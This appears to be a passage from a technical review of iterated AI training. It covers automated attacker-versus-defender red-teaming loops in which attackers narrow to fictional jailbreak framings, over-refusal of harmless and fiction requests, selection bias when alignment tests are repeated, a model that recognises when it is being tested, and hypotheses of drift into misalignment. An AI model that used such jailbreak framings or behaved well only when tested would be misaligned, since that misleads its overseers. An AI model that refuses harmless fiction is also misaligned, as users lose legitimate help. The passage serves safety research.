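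OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to answers with these words. During training, the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers containing the words went into later supervised training, making the next model more likely to use them. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's training data, and GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

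The goblin habit is the better candidate for a trait that grew through repeated training, but OpenAI has not shown that training on earlier models' outputs was necessary. GPT-5.5's training began before anyone had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have created the habit separately in each model. To test the two explanations, OpenAI could train one version with the old reward but no goblin references from earlier models in its training data, and another with those references but a corrected reward. Its actual fix changed both by removing the reward and filtering the words out of the training data.

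## Repeated cycles of attack and safety training

Developers can automate the loop of red-teaming and safety training by training an *attacker* model against a *defender*, the model they want to make safe. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to try to get past the defender's refusals. A judge, usually another model, marks each of the defender's answers as harmful or safe. The attacker learns from its successes through reinforcement learning, and the defender trains on the attacks that worked.

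Even if the defender resists more of the newest attacks each round, the training may be failing in ways that this success rate can't show. The attacker may have settled on a few kinds of attack, so that the defender never learns to handle the rest. The defender may also have lost its resistance to attacks from earlier rounds, or begun to refuse harmless requests that look like attacks.

### Attackers that settle on one approach

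Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, present AdvGRPO, a loop developed at Microsoft that trains both models with GRPO and switches between them every ten steps. The defender was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and half its training prompts were harmless. After up to 500 steps against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, it gave harmful answers much less often on four benchmarks:

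| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% |

The smallest relative improvement was on DAN, a collection of attacks that people had written and shared online. During training, AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed to a few framings, mostly fictional ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may explain the weak result on unfamiliar attacks. They chose a defender checkpoint from when the attacker's reward levelled off, because they expected further training to overfit the defender to the narrow attacks.

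The suggestion is plausible but untested. WildJailbreak's attacks also came from outside the loop, and their success fell by three quarters, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B by the same procedure, one on attacks that its own attacker had discovered through reinforcement learning and the other on attacks from a single existing method. Across tests with five established attack methods, the answers' harmfulness score fell by 43.2% for the first copy and 28.6% for the second, which did well against the method it had trained on but much worse against the others. However, the two training sets differed in content as well as breadth, so variety may not be the whole reason.

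AdvGRPO's attacker still relied on a narrow set of strategies when it was rewarded for token entropy. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1 defender. The ordinary attacker succeeded 83.9% of the time, and its attacks on the same request had an average distance in meaning of 0.30. The entropy reward increased the distance to 0.34 but lowered the success rate to 73.4%. The third attacker used Xu and colleagues' method of balancing updates, described earlier, which kept entropy steady but left the distance at 0.30. These results match those in mathematics, where models could vary their wording while using fewer methods.

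### Twelve rounds, measured from the start

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the narrowing and measure how it developed. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model attacked Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each round updated the attacker twice, rewarding only success, and then updated the defender once with DPO.

Tava measured variety with *attack diversity retention*, or ADR. After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks for request $b$ after $u$ updates, then

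$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as varied as the untrained attacker's. Before training, Tava set a criterion for reduced diversity. The whole 95% confidence interval for the ADR had to lie below 0.75, and the attacker had to remain effective, which included improving its first-try success against the original defender by at least ten percentage points.

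| Run | ADR, round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 | First-try success, start to round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% to 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% to 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% to 77% |

All three runs met the criterion at round 12, and none met it at round 4 or 8. The first run came close at round 8, when its interval reached 0.754. Variety initially increased in two runs, to 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two updates in the second. An experiment that ended after those early updates would have suggested that training makes attacks more varied.

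The size of the loss is less certain than the agreement between runs suggests. Attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer texts tend to have smaller embedding distances even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR at round 12 was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals around these values all stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75. Tava also chose when to stop after seeing that recent measurements were below the threshold, which can make the final intervals look more precise than they are.

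The narrowing was mainly in the mix of successful attacks. Hypothetical or fictional framings rose from 14% of these attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The attacker was not just copying itself, since between 13% and 21% of attack pairs were near-duplicates at the last checkpoint.

### Why attacks narrow

One possible cause of the attacker's loss of variety is that the defender learns to refuse some attacks, so fewer kinds still work and the attacker concentrates on those. If so, freezing the defender should preserve variety. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* with three new runs from the same random seed. Here an iteration is one attacker update, and 24 iterations make 12 rounds.

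| Run | ADR, iteration 12 | Iteration 24 | First below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender updated every round | 0.891 | 0.552 | Iteration 16 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | Iteration 10 |
| Defender updated, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | Iteration 19 |

The attacks narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen. By iteration 24, attacks in the frozen and updated runs were about equally varied, so updating the defender seems to have delayed the loss of variety without preventing it. Halving the learning rate delayed it further, but the attacker in that run also took longer to become successful. At similar success rates, the variety of its attacks was between that of the other two runs.

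The reward is the more likely reason the attacks became less varied. It depends only on success, so the attacker has no incentive to keep the alternatives. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, with an average distance 70% to 93% as large. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous iteration had succeeded, whether or not the defender was changing.

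An attack approach can take over even if it is only modestly more successful than its rivals. Late in the frozen run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded about 60% of the time and the others 47%. If each update trained the attacker to reproduce the mix of its successful attacks, the odds of it using the stronger approach would grow by a factor of 1.28 per update. An approach that started with 10% of attacks would reach 50% after nine updates and 90% after eighteen. In the actual run, 80% to 92% of attacks shared the same first four words by the end. Training the defender to refuse the leading approach would reduce that approach's advantage, which would explain a delay, but the takeover would stop only if the approach became no more successful than its rivals.

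Tava's defender never came close to that. Each update took only about 12 gradient steps, and in the last four iterations attacks still succeeded against the updated defender 57% to 65% of the time. More thorough defender training might have produced a different result.

Each of the three runs also used only one seed, and chance differences were large. The updated and frozen runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. The three runs in the earlier study, which also updated the defender, had values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, well below the new updated run's 0.891. Compared with the average of all four updated runs, the frozen run's early deficit is about 0.27 instead of 0.39. Tava also did not change the reward, so the evidence that the reward is the cause comes from associations within the runs and from the weakness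 of the other explanations.

These results suggest that attacks can narrow without repeated rounds. An attacker trained against a frozen defender is in effect going through one long round of reinforcement learning, and its attacks narrow in the same way that a model's solutions to mathematics problems can. Repetition matters because the narrowed attacks become the next defender's training data. In the updated run, hypothetical framings rose from 16% of the attacks in the defender's data in the first round to 56% in the sixth. Neither of Tava's studies tested whether a defender trained on narrowed attacks is weaker against other kinds of attack.

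### Self-play with varied attacks

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender and learns continuously from both roles. Its attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

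This doesn't necessarily contradict Tava, whose attacker was also far more varied at iteration 12 when the defender was changing. Comparing two attackers at one point in training can't show whether a changing defender prevents the loss of variety or only delays it. But Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that self-play kept variety high throughout training, and other features of their method may have helped. They used 26,000 starting prompts, half of them harmless, while Tava used 96. Their attacker had to preserve the intent of each prompt, and it could win by making a harmless request look dangerous enough for the defender to refuse.

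The model also reasoned privately before each move. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues removed this reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of the methods they compared, even though the defender was still adapting. An adapting defender is therefore not enough to keep attacks varied.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward model. If the attacker has stopped trying other approaches, the players have not necessarily reached an equilibrium, because one of those approaches might still work. Both players' rewards can level off in this case too, so a plateau is weak evidence of safety.

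### Testing new defenders on old attacks

To find out whether a defender has lost old defences, developers can save the successful attacks from every round and test every later defender on them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, call this *cross-round defence efficacy*:

$$\mathrm{CRDE}_{i,j} = \text{share of round } j\text{'s successful attacks that the defence from round } i \text{ blocks}$$

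Each new defence should block at least as many of a fixed set of old attacks as the previous one did. If the round 2 defence blocks 85% of the round 1 attacks and the round 4 defence blocks only 60% of them, protection against those attacks has weakened, even if the round 4 defence does better on new attacks than any earlier defence.

In RvB's four rounds, each new guardrail handled earlier attacks better than its predecessors had and blocked few harmless prompts. Against fresh attacks, the defence success rate rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of tries before a successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1. The final guardrail also did better than the first on four outside benchmarks.

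However, RvB's guardrail is a set of written rules that another model applies to incoming prompts, and RvB does not train the model's weights. Each round adds rules without erasing the old ones, whereas new training can overwrite old behaviour in a model's weights. Huang and colleagues also checked each new set of rules against harmless prompts, which helps explain why the guardrail blocked so few. The result shows that repeated attack and repair can accumulate defences when the system stores them separately, but it doesn't show that fine-tuned models will keep theirs.

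*EvoDefense* (2026) reports results after 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds of another adaptive defence. Most of the improvement came by the second round. For one Qwen model, the success rate of one attack method fell from 8.1% to 2.8%, but the rate for another method stayed at 4.4% for two rounds and then rose to 6.6% by the fifth. An old defence may have weakened, but the rise is small enough that it could also be noise.

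### Refusing harmless requests

Several of these loops train the defender on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests to keep it from refusing everything. One is *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

The kind of harmless request also matters. If the attacks are mostly fictional and the harmless requests are ordinary questions, a defender can do well by refusing fiction, as CHASE's defender appears to have done. After one cycle, it refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, but it answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It answered 96% of those about public figures' privacy and 8% of those set in games or stories. Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured 92.4% on XSTest for the same Llama model before this kind of safety training. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the pattern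 is justified because real attacks often use fiction, but it makes the model much less useful to anyone who wants help with a novel. Over-refusal can appear after a single cycle, but repeated cycles could make it worse if the attacks narrow and teach the defender to refuse one style of writing.

In Tava's first study, refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most two out of 56 (3.6 percentage points) at any check, and in the follow-up by at most one. These results are encouraging, but the prompts were ordinary instructions of the kind that CHASE's defender also answered without trouble. Tava's defenders remained easy to attack, so they may have had too little safety training to become overcautious.

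Other loops give results on prompts that resemble attacks. The table shows how many the defender answered before and after training:

| Defender | XSTest | Harmless prompts in WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, trained with a 7B attacker | 95.6% to 95.6% | 99.2% to 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, trained with a 14B attacker | 95.6% to 93.6% | 99.2% to 88.8% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 14B | 95.6% to 96.3% | 99.2% to 96.9% |
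| Self-RedTeam, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% to 94.9% | 98.4% to 93.6% |

In AdvGRPO, training against a stronger attacker made the defender safer but also made it refuse more. Self-RedTeam mostly avoided this trade-off, perhaps because its attacker also created misleading but harmless prompts for the defender to train on. These prompts were not enough on their own, since the Llama version without hidden reasoning answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Exact comparisons between studies are risky. For Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, Liu, Jiang and colleagues report 96.0% on XSTest, while Bullwinkel and colleagues list 82.8%, a figure they took from a third study.

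### Rewards for novelty, past opponents and outside attacks

If rewarding only success causes narrowing, the most direct remedy is to change the reward. Suppose a successful attack earns one point plus a bonus equal to the share of recent attacks that used a different approach. With the success rates of 60% and 47% from the earlier calculation, the two approaches earn the same average reward when the stronger one makes up 68% of attacks. Training would stop favouring the stronger approach at that point instead of pushing its share towards 100%. The attacker would succeed slightly less often, but the defender would keep training against both approaches.

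The bonus has to measure strategy, or the attacker could collect it by rewording the same attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose such a bonus but have not tested it in AdvGRPO. The bonus could also have side effects, as Punjwani and Goldblum's novelty reward did in mathematics.

Training against a pool of past opponents also protects old defences. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) keep every attacker and defender from earlier rounds and score each attacker against each defender. They use these scores to calculate a mixture of opponents that is hard to exploit. Each new attacker trains against the mixture of defenders, with a bonus for differing from past attackers, and then joins the pool. New defenders train against a mixture of past attackers, which works like replay.

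The method takes more computation as the pool grows. Ten attackers and ten defenders have 100 pairings, and adding one of each requires 21 more. Ma and colleagues prove that the method approaches an equilibrium under certain conditions, including that the bonus for variety fades to zero. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the attacks stay varied. Ma and colleagues also attribute the loss of variety to training against a fixed defender, but Tava's results suggest that a changing defender may not be enough to prevent it. A pool of attackers that all rely on one approach would preserve that approach and add little else.

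Attacks from outside the loop can cover approaches that the loop's attacker never finds, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend adding stylistically varied ones to the defender's training. Outside attacks work less well as a replacement for the loop. CHASE's comparison shows the weakness of relying on one outside method. In Self-RedTeam's tests, a 14-billion-parameter defender trained on a fixed set of attacks gave harmful answers to 50.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks, compared with 37.2% after self-play. The fixed-set defender also answered more harmless prompts, 98.8% against 96.9%, so part of the difference may come from the self-play defender being more cautious.

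Developers could combine a novelty reward for the attacker, past and outside attacks in the defender's data, and harmless prompts written in the same styles as the attacks, since these remedies address different parts of the problem. They could also reject updates that do damage. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a loop that tries several training recipes in each round and, among those that pass a check on existing safety and general ability, keeps the one with the largest safety gain. If none passes, the loop keeps the current model and stops. This can prevent a known kind of damage from reaching later rounds if the check measures it reliably.

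## Selecting models with the same alignment tests again and again

A check that rejects bad updates, like the one in Safin-1.5's loop, also determines which models are kept. Developers run a similar loop by hand. They test a model for deception, sycophancy or unsafe answers, adjust the training if it fails, retrain and test again. The more often they do this, the less they can learn from a pass, even if they never train a model on the test.

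### Training on a test and choosing by it

Developers can add a test's score to the training objective, so that every gradient step pushes the model towards passing, or they can leave the test out of training and use it only to choose which finished model to keep. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example where this choice matters a great deal.

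Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models from randomly chosen ideas and throws away the failures until one passes, the chance that the passing model is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%$$

If the developer instead trains every model to pass, the chance is probably close to the original 10%. The example assumes that any misaligned model that fails the test is similar to another misaligned model that passes, so training can make it pass with a small change that leaves it misaligned.

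The post concludes that developers should use misalignment detectors to choose between models but never train against the detectors. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that some measures are more useful in training while others are more useful when held back from it.

Selecting models also requires decent candidates and a decent test. If only 1% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

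Testing, adjusting and retraining falls between the two approaches. Developers don't compute a gradient from the test score, but each result influences what they try next, so information about the test still reaches the training.

### Repeated attempts at one test

Selecting a version because it passed is enough to bias the test result. If every version is flawed and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40% for ten versions and, as calculated earlier, 64% for twenty, even though none has improved. Someone who hears only that the released model passed a test with a 5% error rate will badly underestimate the risk that it is flawed.

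This failure requires repeated testing, but it can happen within a single round of training. Twenty candidates trained side by side would give the same 64%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make a pass less likely or more likely than if they were. If all the versions share one flaw, and there is a 5% chance that the test cannot detect it, then either every version passes or none does. Twenty attempts then carry the same 5% risk as one. But if developers learn something from each failure about what the test detects, later versions become more likely to pass. If the chance of passing rises from 5% by one percentage point after each failure, ten attempts give a 63% chance of a pass instead of 40%.

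A pass that comes after many failures is also weaker evidence of alignment if training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post points out that they probably do, since alignment may turn out to be easy or hard. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, the chance is only 21%, because nine failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. A developer who reports a pass should therefore also report the failures that came before it.

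### The best of several noisy scores

Many alignment tests give a score rather than a pass or fail. If ten equally good models take a test with normally distributed random error, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations of that error above the model's true score. With twenty models, the average gap is about 1.9 standard deviations.

For example, suppose ten models all give unsafe answers 10% of the time, and a developer tests each on its own random set of 400 prompts. The standard deviation of the measured rate is 1.5 percentage points, so the apparent winner's measured rate will be just under 8% on average. If all ten models answer the same prompts, the errors in their measured rates tend to go in the same direction, which makes choosing between them more reliable. If these errors have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's advantage from luck falls by half.

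Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics. Each run produced between 10 and 31 checkpoints. They split the test questions in half at random, picked the checkpoint that did best on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the questions used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the others, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

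Larger test sets helped only a little. In 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on about 300 separate questions instead of 32 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points. Even then, it measured only 0.01 points better than the final checkpoint, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Each set of checkpoints came from a single training run, so they may have differed less than models from separate rounds would. A test should help a developer more than these results suggest when one model is much better than another.

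Companies also choose among many versions when they compete on public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test several private versions there and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputes how much this raises scores. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to a score, which corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes against an equally good model.

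LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is true of the bias from choosing a model that scored well partly by luck, because votes cast after the choice are independent of it. A fixed set of alignment scenarios can't correct this bias unless developers write new scenarios. New votes also can't remove the advantage a model gains from training on the ranking's own data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that this advantage can be much larger than the one from lucky selection.

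A modest remedy is to report every model that could plausibly be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that, in data modelled on a public ranking of open models, the reported winner was actually the best at most 58% of the time when the prompts varied. Its proposed statistical correction gave a set of possible winners, which contained between 8 and 35 models. A developer selecting for alignment could use a different test to choose from such a set.

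### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

The discussion so far has assumed that the candidates stay equally good from one attempt to the next, but they might get worse. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment each time with fixed, unreliable tests. The modifications can be rounds of training or changes to an agent's long-term memory.

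The argument starts from the premise that changes perturb a model's values. In support, Clymer and colleagues cite *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, in which Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied how agents depart from their assigned goals over time. Clymer and colleagues also cite research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safety training, as it did in Bach and colleagues' experiments. But losing the habit of refusing is different from acquiring a harmful goal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model with no training in harmlessness or honesty, wrote mostly benign chains of thought.

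Clymer and colleagues also ran a small test. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ordinary instructions, then gave it dilemmas in which it could break the law to preserve itself or gain power. Its choices hardly changed. With GPT-4o-mini, misaligned choices became more common and then less common, which doesn't fit steady drift. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* takes the premise more seriously, arguing that a model with mostly benign motives during testing could develop dangerous ones in use.

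Few people would dispute the next premise, that fixed tests are imperfect, but imperfect tests may still be good enough, especially in combination. In the example where 10% of models are aligned, requiring a model to pass two tests instead of one raises the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%, if the tests' errors are independent. Developers can also improve their tests between rounds. Clymer and colleagues expect models to get better at hiding misalignment, but also expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of detecting it.

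The argument then assumes that undetected faults survive, since developers remove only the faults they find. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that some faults may be hard to find because models with very different motives can behave almost identically in training and then act very differently in deployment. However, a model with a hidden fault passes the test no more often than a sound one, so hidden faults become more common only if new ones appear faster than later changes undo them. Selection also favours stable agents. If 99% of agents become misaligned after a day and 1% after a year, developers will catch most of the first group early, and the second group will come to dominate.

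The last premise explains why changes would create more hidden faults than they remove. It holds that faulty configurations greatly outnumber sound ones, so random changes are more likely to lead from sound to faulty than back. Clymer and colleagues divide this *counting argument* into three claims:

- Among models that perform well in training, the misaligned ones occupy a much larger region of the space of possible weights than the aligned ones.
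- A model can move from the aligned region to the misaligned one without doing noticeably worse in training along the way.
- Long training tends to end in the larger region, wherever it began.

Clymer and colleagues know of no experiments that test these claims. They also note that the argument is weaker than it seems. Like alignment, misalignment that passes every test and does the job well is a very specific configuration. The path between the two may be blocked if hiding a fault makes a model slightly worse at its tasks. Most misaligned behaviour that Clymer and colleagues had seen resembled characters from the pre-training text or behaviour that training had rewarded, not goals that a model had arrived at by chance.

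They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents, though it might describe more capable systems better. Even if it is true, they think drift may be too slow to matter. The trait experiments described earlier give the hypothesis little support, since most traits persisted or faded unless the labels favoured them in every round. However, those experiments followed simple traits, and none involved trying to escape a test.

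### Two toy models of drift

Clymer and colleagues' first toy model starts with 10,000 aligned agents. Each agent is either detectable or undetectable and has a fixed chance of becoming misaligned at every step. After each step, developers replace the detectable misaligned agents with aligned ones. The replacements' detectability and chance of becoming misaligned come from values in the current population.

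Alignment falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The reason is that the agents most prone to drift do so early, leaving the stable ones. An agent that has stayed aligned for ten steps probably takes more than ten steps to drift, and one that has stayed aligned for a thousand probably takes more than a thousand. The chance of drifting at step $t$ therefore falls roughly as $1/t$. If undetected drift claims a share $c/t$ of the population at step $t$, the total after $T$ steps is

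$$c\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T\right)\approx c\,(\ln T+0.58)$$

With $c$ at 2%, the population loses 15% of its aligned agents after a thousand steps and only 29% after a million. If every agent instead had the same 0.1% chance of undetected drift at each step, selection would have no stable agents to favour, and 63% of the population would be misaligned after a thousand steps.

The result therefore depends on how many very stable agents there are at the start. When Clymer and colleagues used a population with fewer of them, much more misalignment built up before the drift slowed. Each agent's drift rate is also fixed in the model. In practice, a new round of training, a longer memory or a harder task could make a stable agent unstable, and its record in earlier rounds would then be a poor guide to its later behavior.

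The second toy model represents training on a test instead of using it to select models. Training increases a model's capability and a detector's reading of its alignment, which can't exceed 100%. Occasionally, a small push lowers the model's true alignment. Training can also change the detector's bias, so after a low reading, the model becomes more aligned and the detector starts to overstate its alignment.

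Suppose each push lowers true alignment by two percentage points, and half of the correction comes from better alignment and half from added bias. Each push then permanently lowers true alignment by one point. After fifty pushes, true alignment is 50%, while the detector still reads 100%. Random noise in the detector also increases the bias, because every false alarm leads to an unneeded correction.

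When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for biasing the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. Real models might face a similar penalty if a detector relies on internal representations that the model also needs for its work, but the size of that penalty is unknown. In general, developers should trust a detector's readings less as they optimise against it more.

Both models assume a source of misalignment, so neither is evidence that real systems drift. They show which quantities to measure: how often changes harm alignment, how much stability varies between systems, and how much capability a system loses by evading detection.

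### Reusing test data

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a developer keeps testing on the same data and adapts to the results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show that this can inflate test scores. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 *holdout* examples, which were set aside for testing. Each example had 10,000 random features and a random label, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. They kept the features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout data.

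Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the holdout data. The program compares each model's training score with its holdout score. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the program returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores. Small random changes to the threshold make it harder to work out the exact holdout score.

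Because most answers reveal so little, the developer can't easily tailor a model to the holdout data. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can answer accurately grows exponentially with the number of holdout examples $n$, as long as the number of overfitted models stays somewhat below $n^2$. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. However, its answers can be off by as much as the threshold.

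Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler rule for competitions. The ranking shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the largest error in the best score grows at most as

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With ordinary rankings, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k}$, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can multiply it by ten. Under the Ladder, the same increase can multiply the error by only about 1.4. Blum and Hardt prove that any method's error must be at least of the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ in the worst case, so no method can avoid some growth.

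Overfitting is often much milder in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt found little of it in submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, and the Ladder's ranking was very close to the original. Still, the Ladder protects less well against overfitting when several teams share a test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts using it.

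An AI company could apply the same idea by having a separate team keep the alignment test and tell developers only whether a new version is clearly better. This would make it harder for developers to learn from failures, because the details that help them fix a fault also help them fit the test and so would be withheld. Many alignment tests also have only a few dozen detailed scenarios, while these methods call for thousands of examples.

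### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A larger test set or a reusable holdout reduces only one of two errors in a score:

$$\text{score}-\text{truth}=\underbrace{(\text{score}-\text{long-run score})}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(\text{long-run score}-\text{truth})}_{\text{wrong measure}}$$

The long-run score is what a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Dwork and colleagues' guarantees apply when the holdout examples are random samples from the situations that matter, in which case the long-run score accurately measures the model's behavior in those situations. Alignment tests sample artificial scenarios instead. If a model behaves well in such scenarios and badly elsewhere, testing it on more of them won't reveal the bad behavior.

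Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, is a partial example. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios grew during training and influenced some of its behaviour. When researchers suppressed that recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model still seemed at least as aligned as its predecessors, so the tests had probably overstated a real improvement.

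Selection makes this kind of overstatement larger. Suppose the ten candidates vary in true alignment, and the amount by which the test overstates it varies independently and just as widely. Choosing the candidate with the highest long-run score gives an apparent gain of 2.2 standard deviations of true alignment, but a real gain of only 1.1. A perfect test would have given 1.5. Choosing by the flawed test still helps on average, but no amount of extra data closes the gap. Choosing this way could do harm if one candidate behaved well only when tested, because that candidate might win every time.

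In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied this kind of selection over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a real value. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but has negative value. When scores and values were unrelated, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% to 35%. When scores matched values perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

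In another version, 10% of the beliefs came from a deceptive group, and 32% were deceptive at the end. Comparing these figures exaggerates the growth, because some beliefs from a neutral group also counted as deceptive from the start. The simulated beliefs are also fixed and independent of one another, unlike those in a real model.

Replacing test questions as the population changed did not help by itself, and slightly lowered the average real value. Making the scores track real value more closely reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Combining better scoring, new questions and random variation in beliefs reduced it by 8.7 points and kept test scores about the same. Eicher did not test these changes in pairs, so we can't tell from the simulation how much the new questions contributed once the scoring had improved.

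## Measuring the whole series of models instead of the last one

A test of the last model gives its score but not how training reached it. Developers need that history to decide whether to run another round, return to an earlier model or look for a fault. In this invented example, four series of models end with the same score out of 100:

| Series | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
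|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Peak and decline | 60 | 78 | 88 | 85 | 80 |
| Loss and recovery | 60 | 45 | 50 | 68 | 80 |
| Rising average | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| A tenth of the prompts in the rising average | 60 | 52 | 44 | 36 | 28 |

If scores peak at round 3 and then decline, the round 3 model is the better one to release, and a sixth round could make things worse. If scores drop at round 2 and then recover, the final model may be fine, but anyone who used the round 2 model got a worse one than before, and the cause of the drop could return. If the average rises while scores on one group of prompts fall, the developer can't distinguish this from a steady gain without scoring that group separately.

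A new release can also improve on some tests and get worse on others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn tests about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

### Every model against every test

Testing new defenders on old attacks, as in RvB, is part of a more general tool: a table with a row for each round's model and a column for each round's test. Suppose a developer writes new attacks every round and measures how often each model refuses them:

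| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 model | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Round 2 model | 84% | 90% | 72% | 61% |
| Round 3 model | 77% | 85% | 90% | 73% |
| Round 4 model | 70% | 79% | 86% | 90% |

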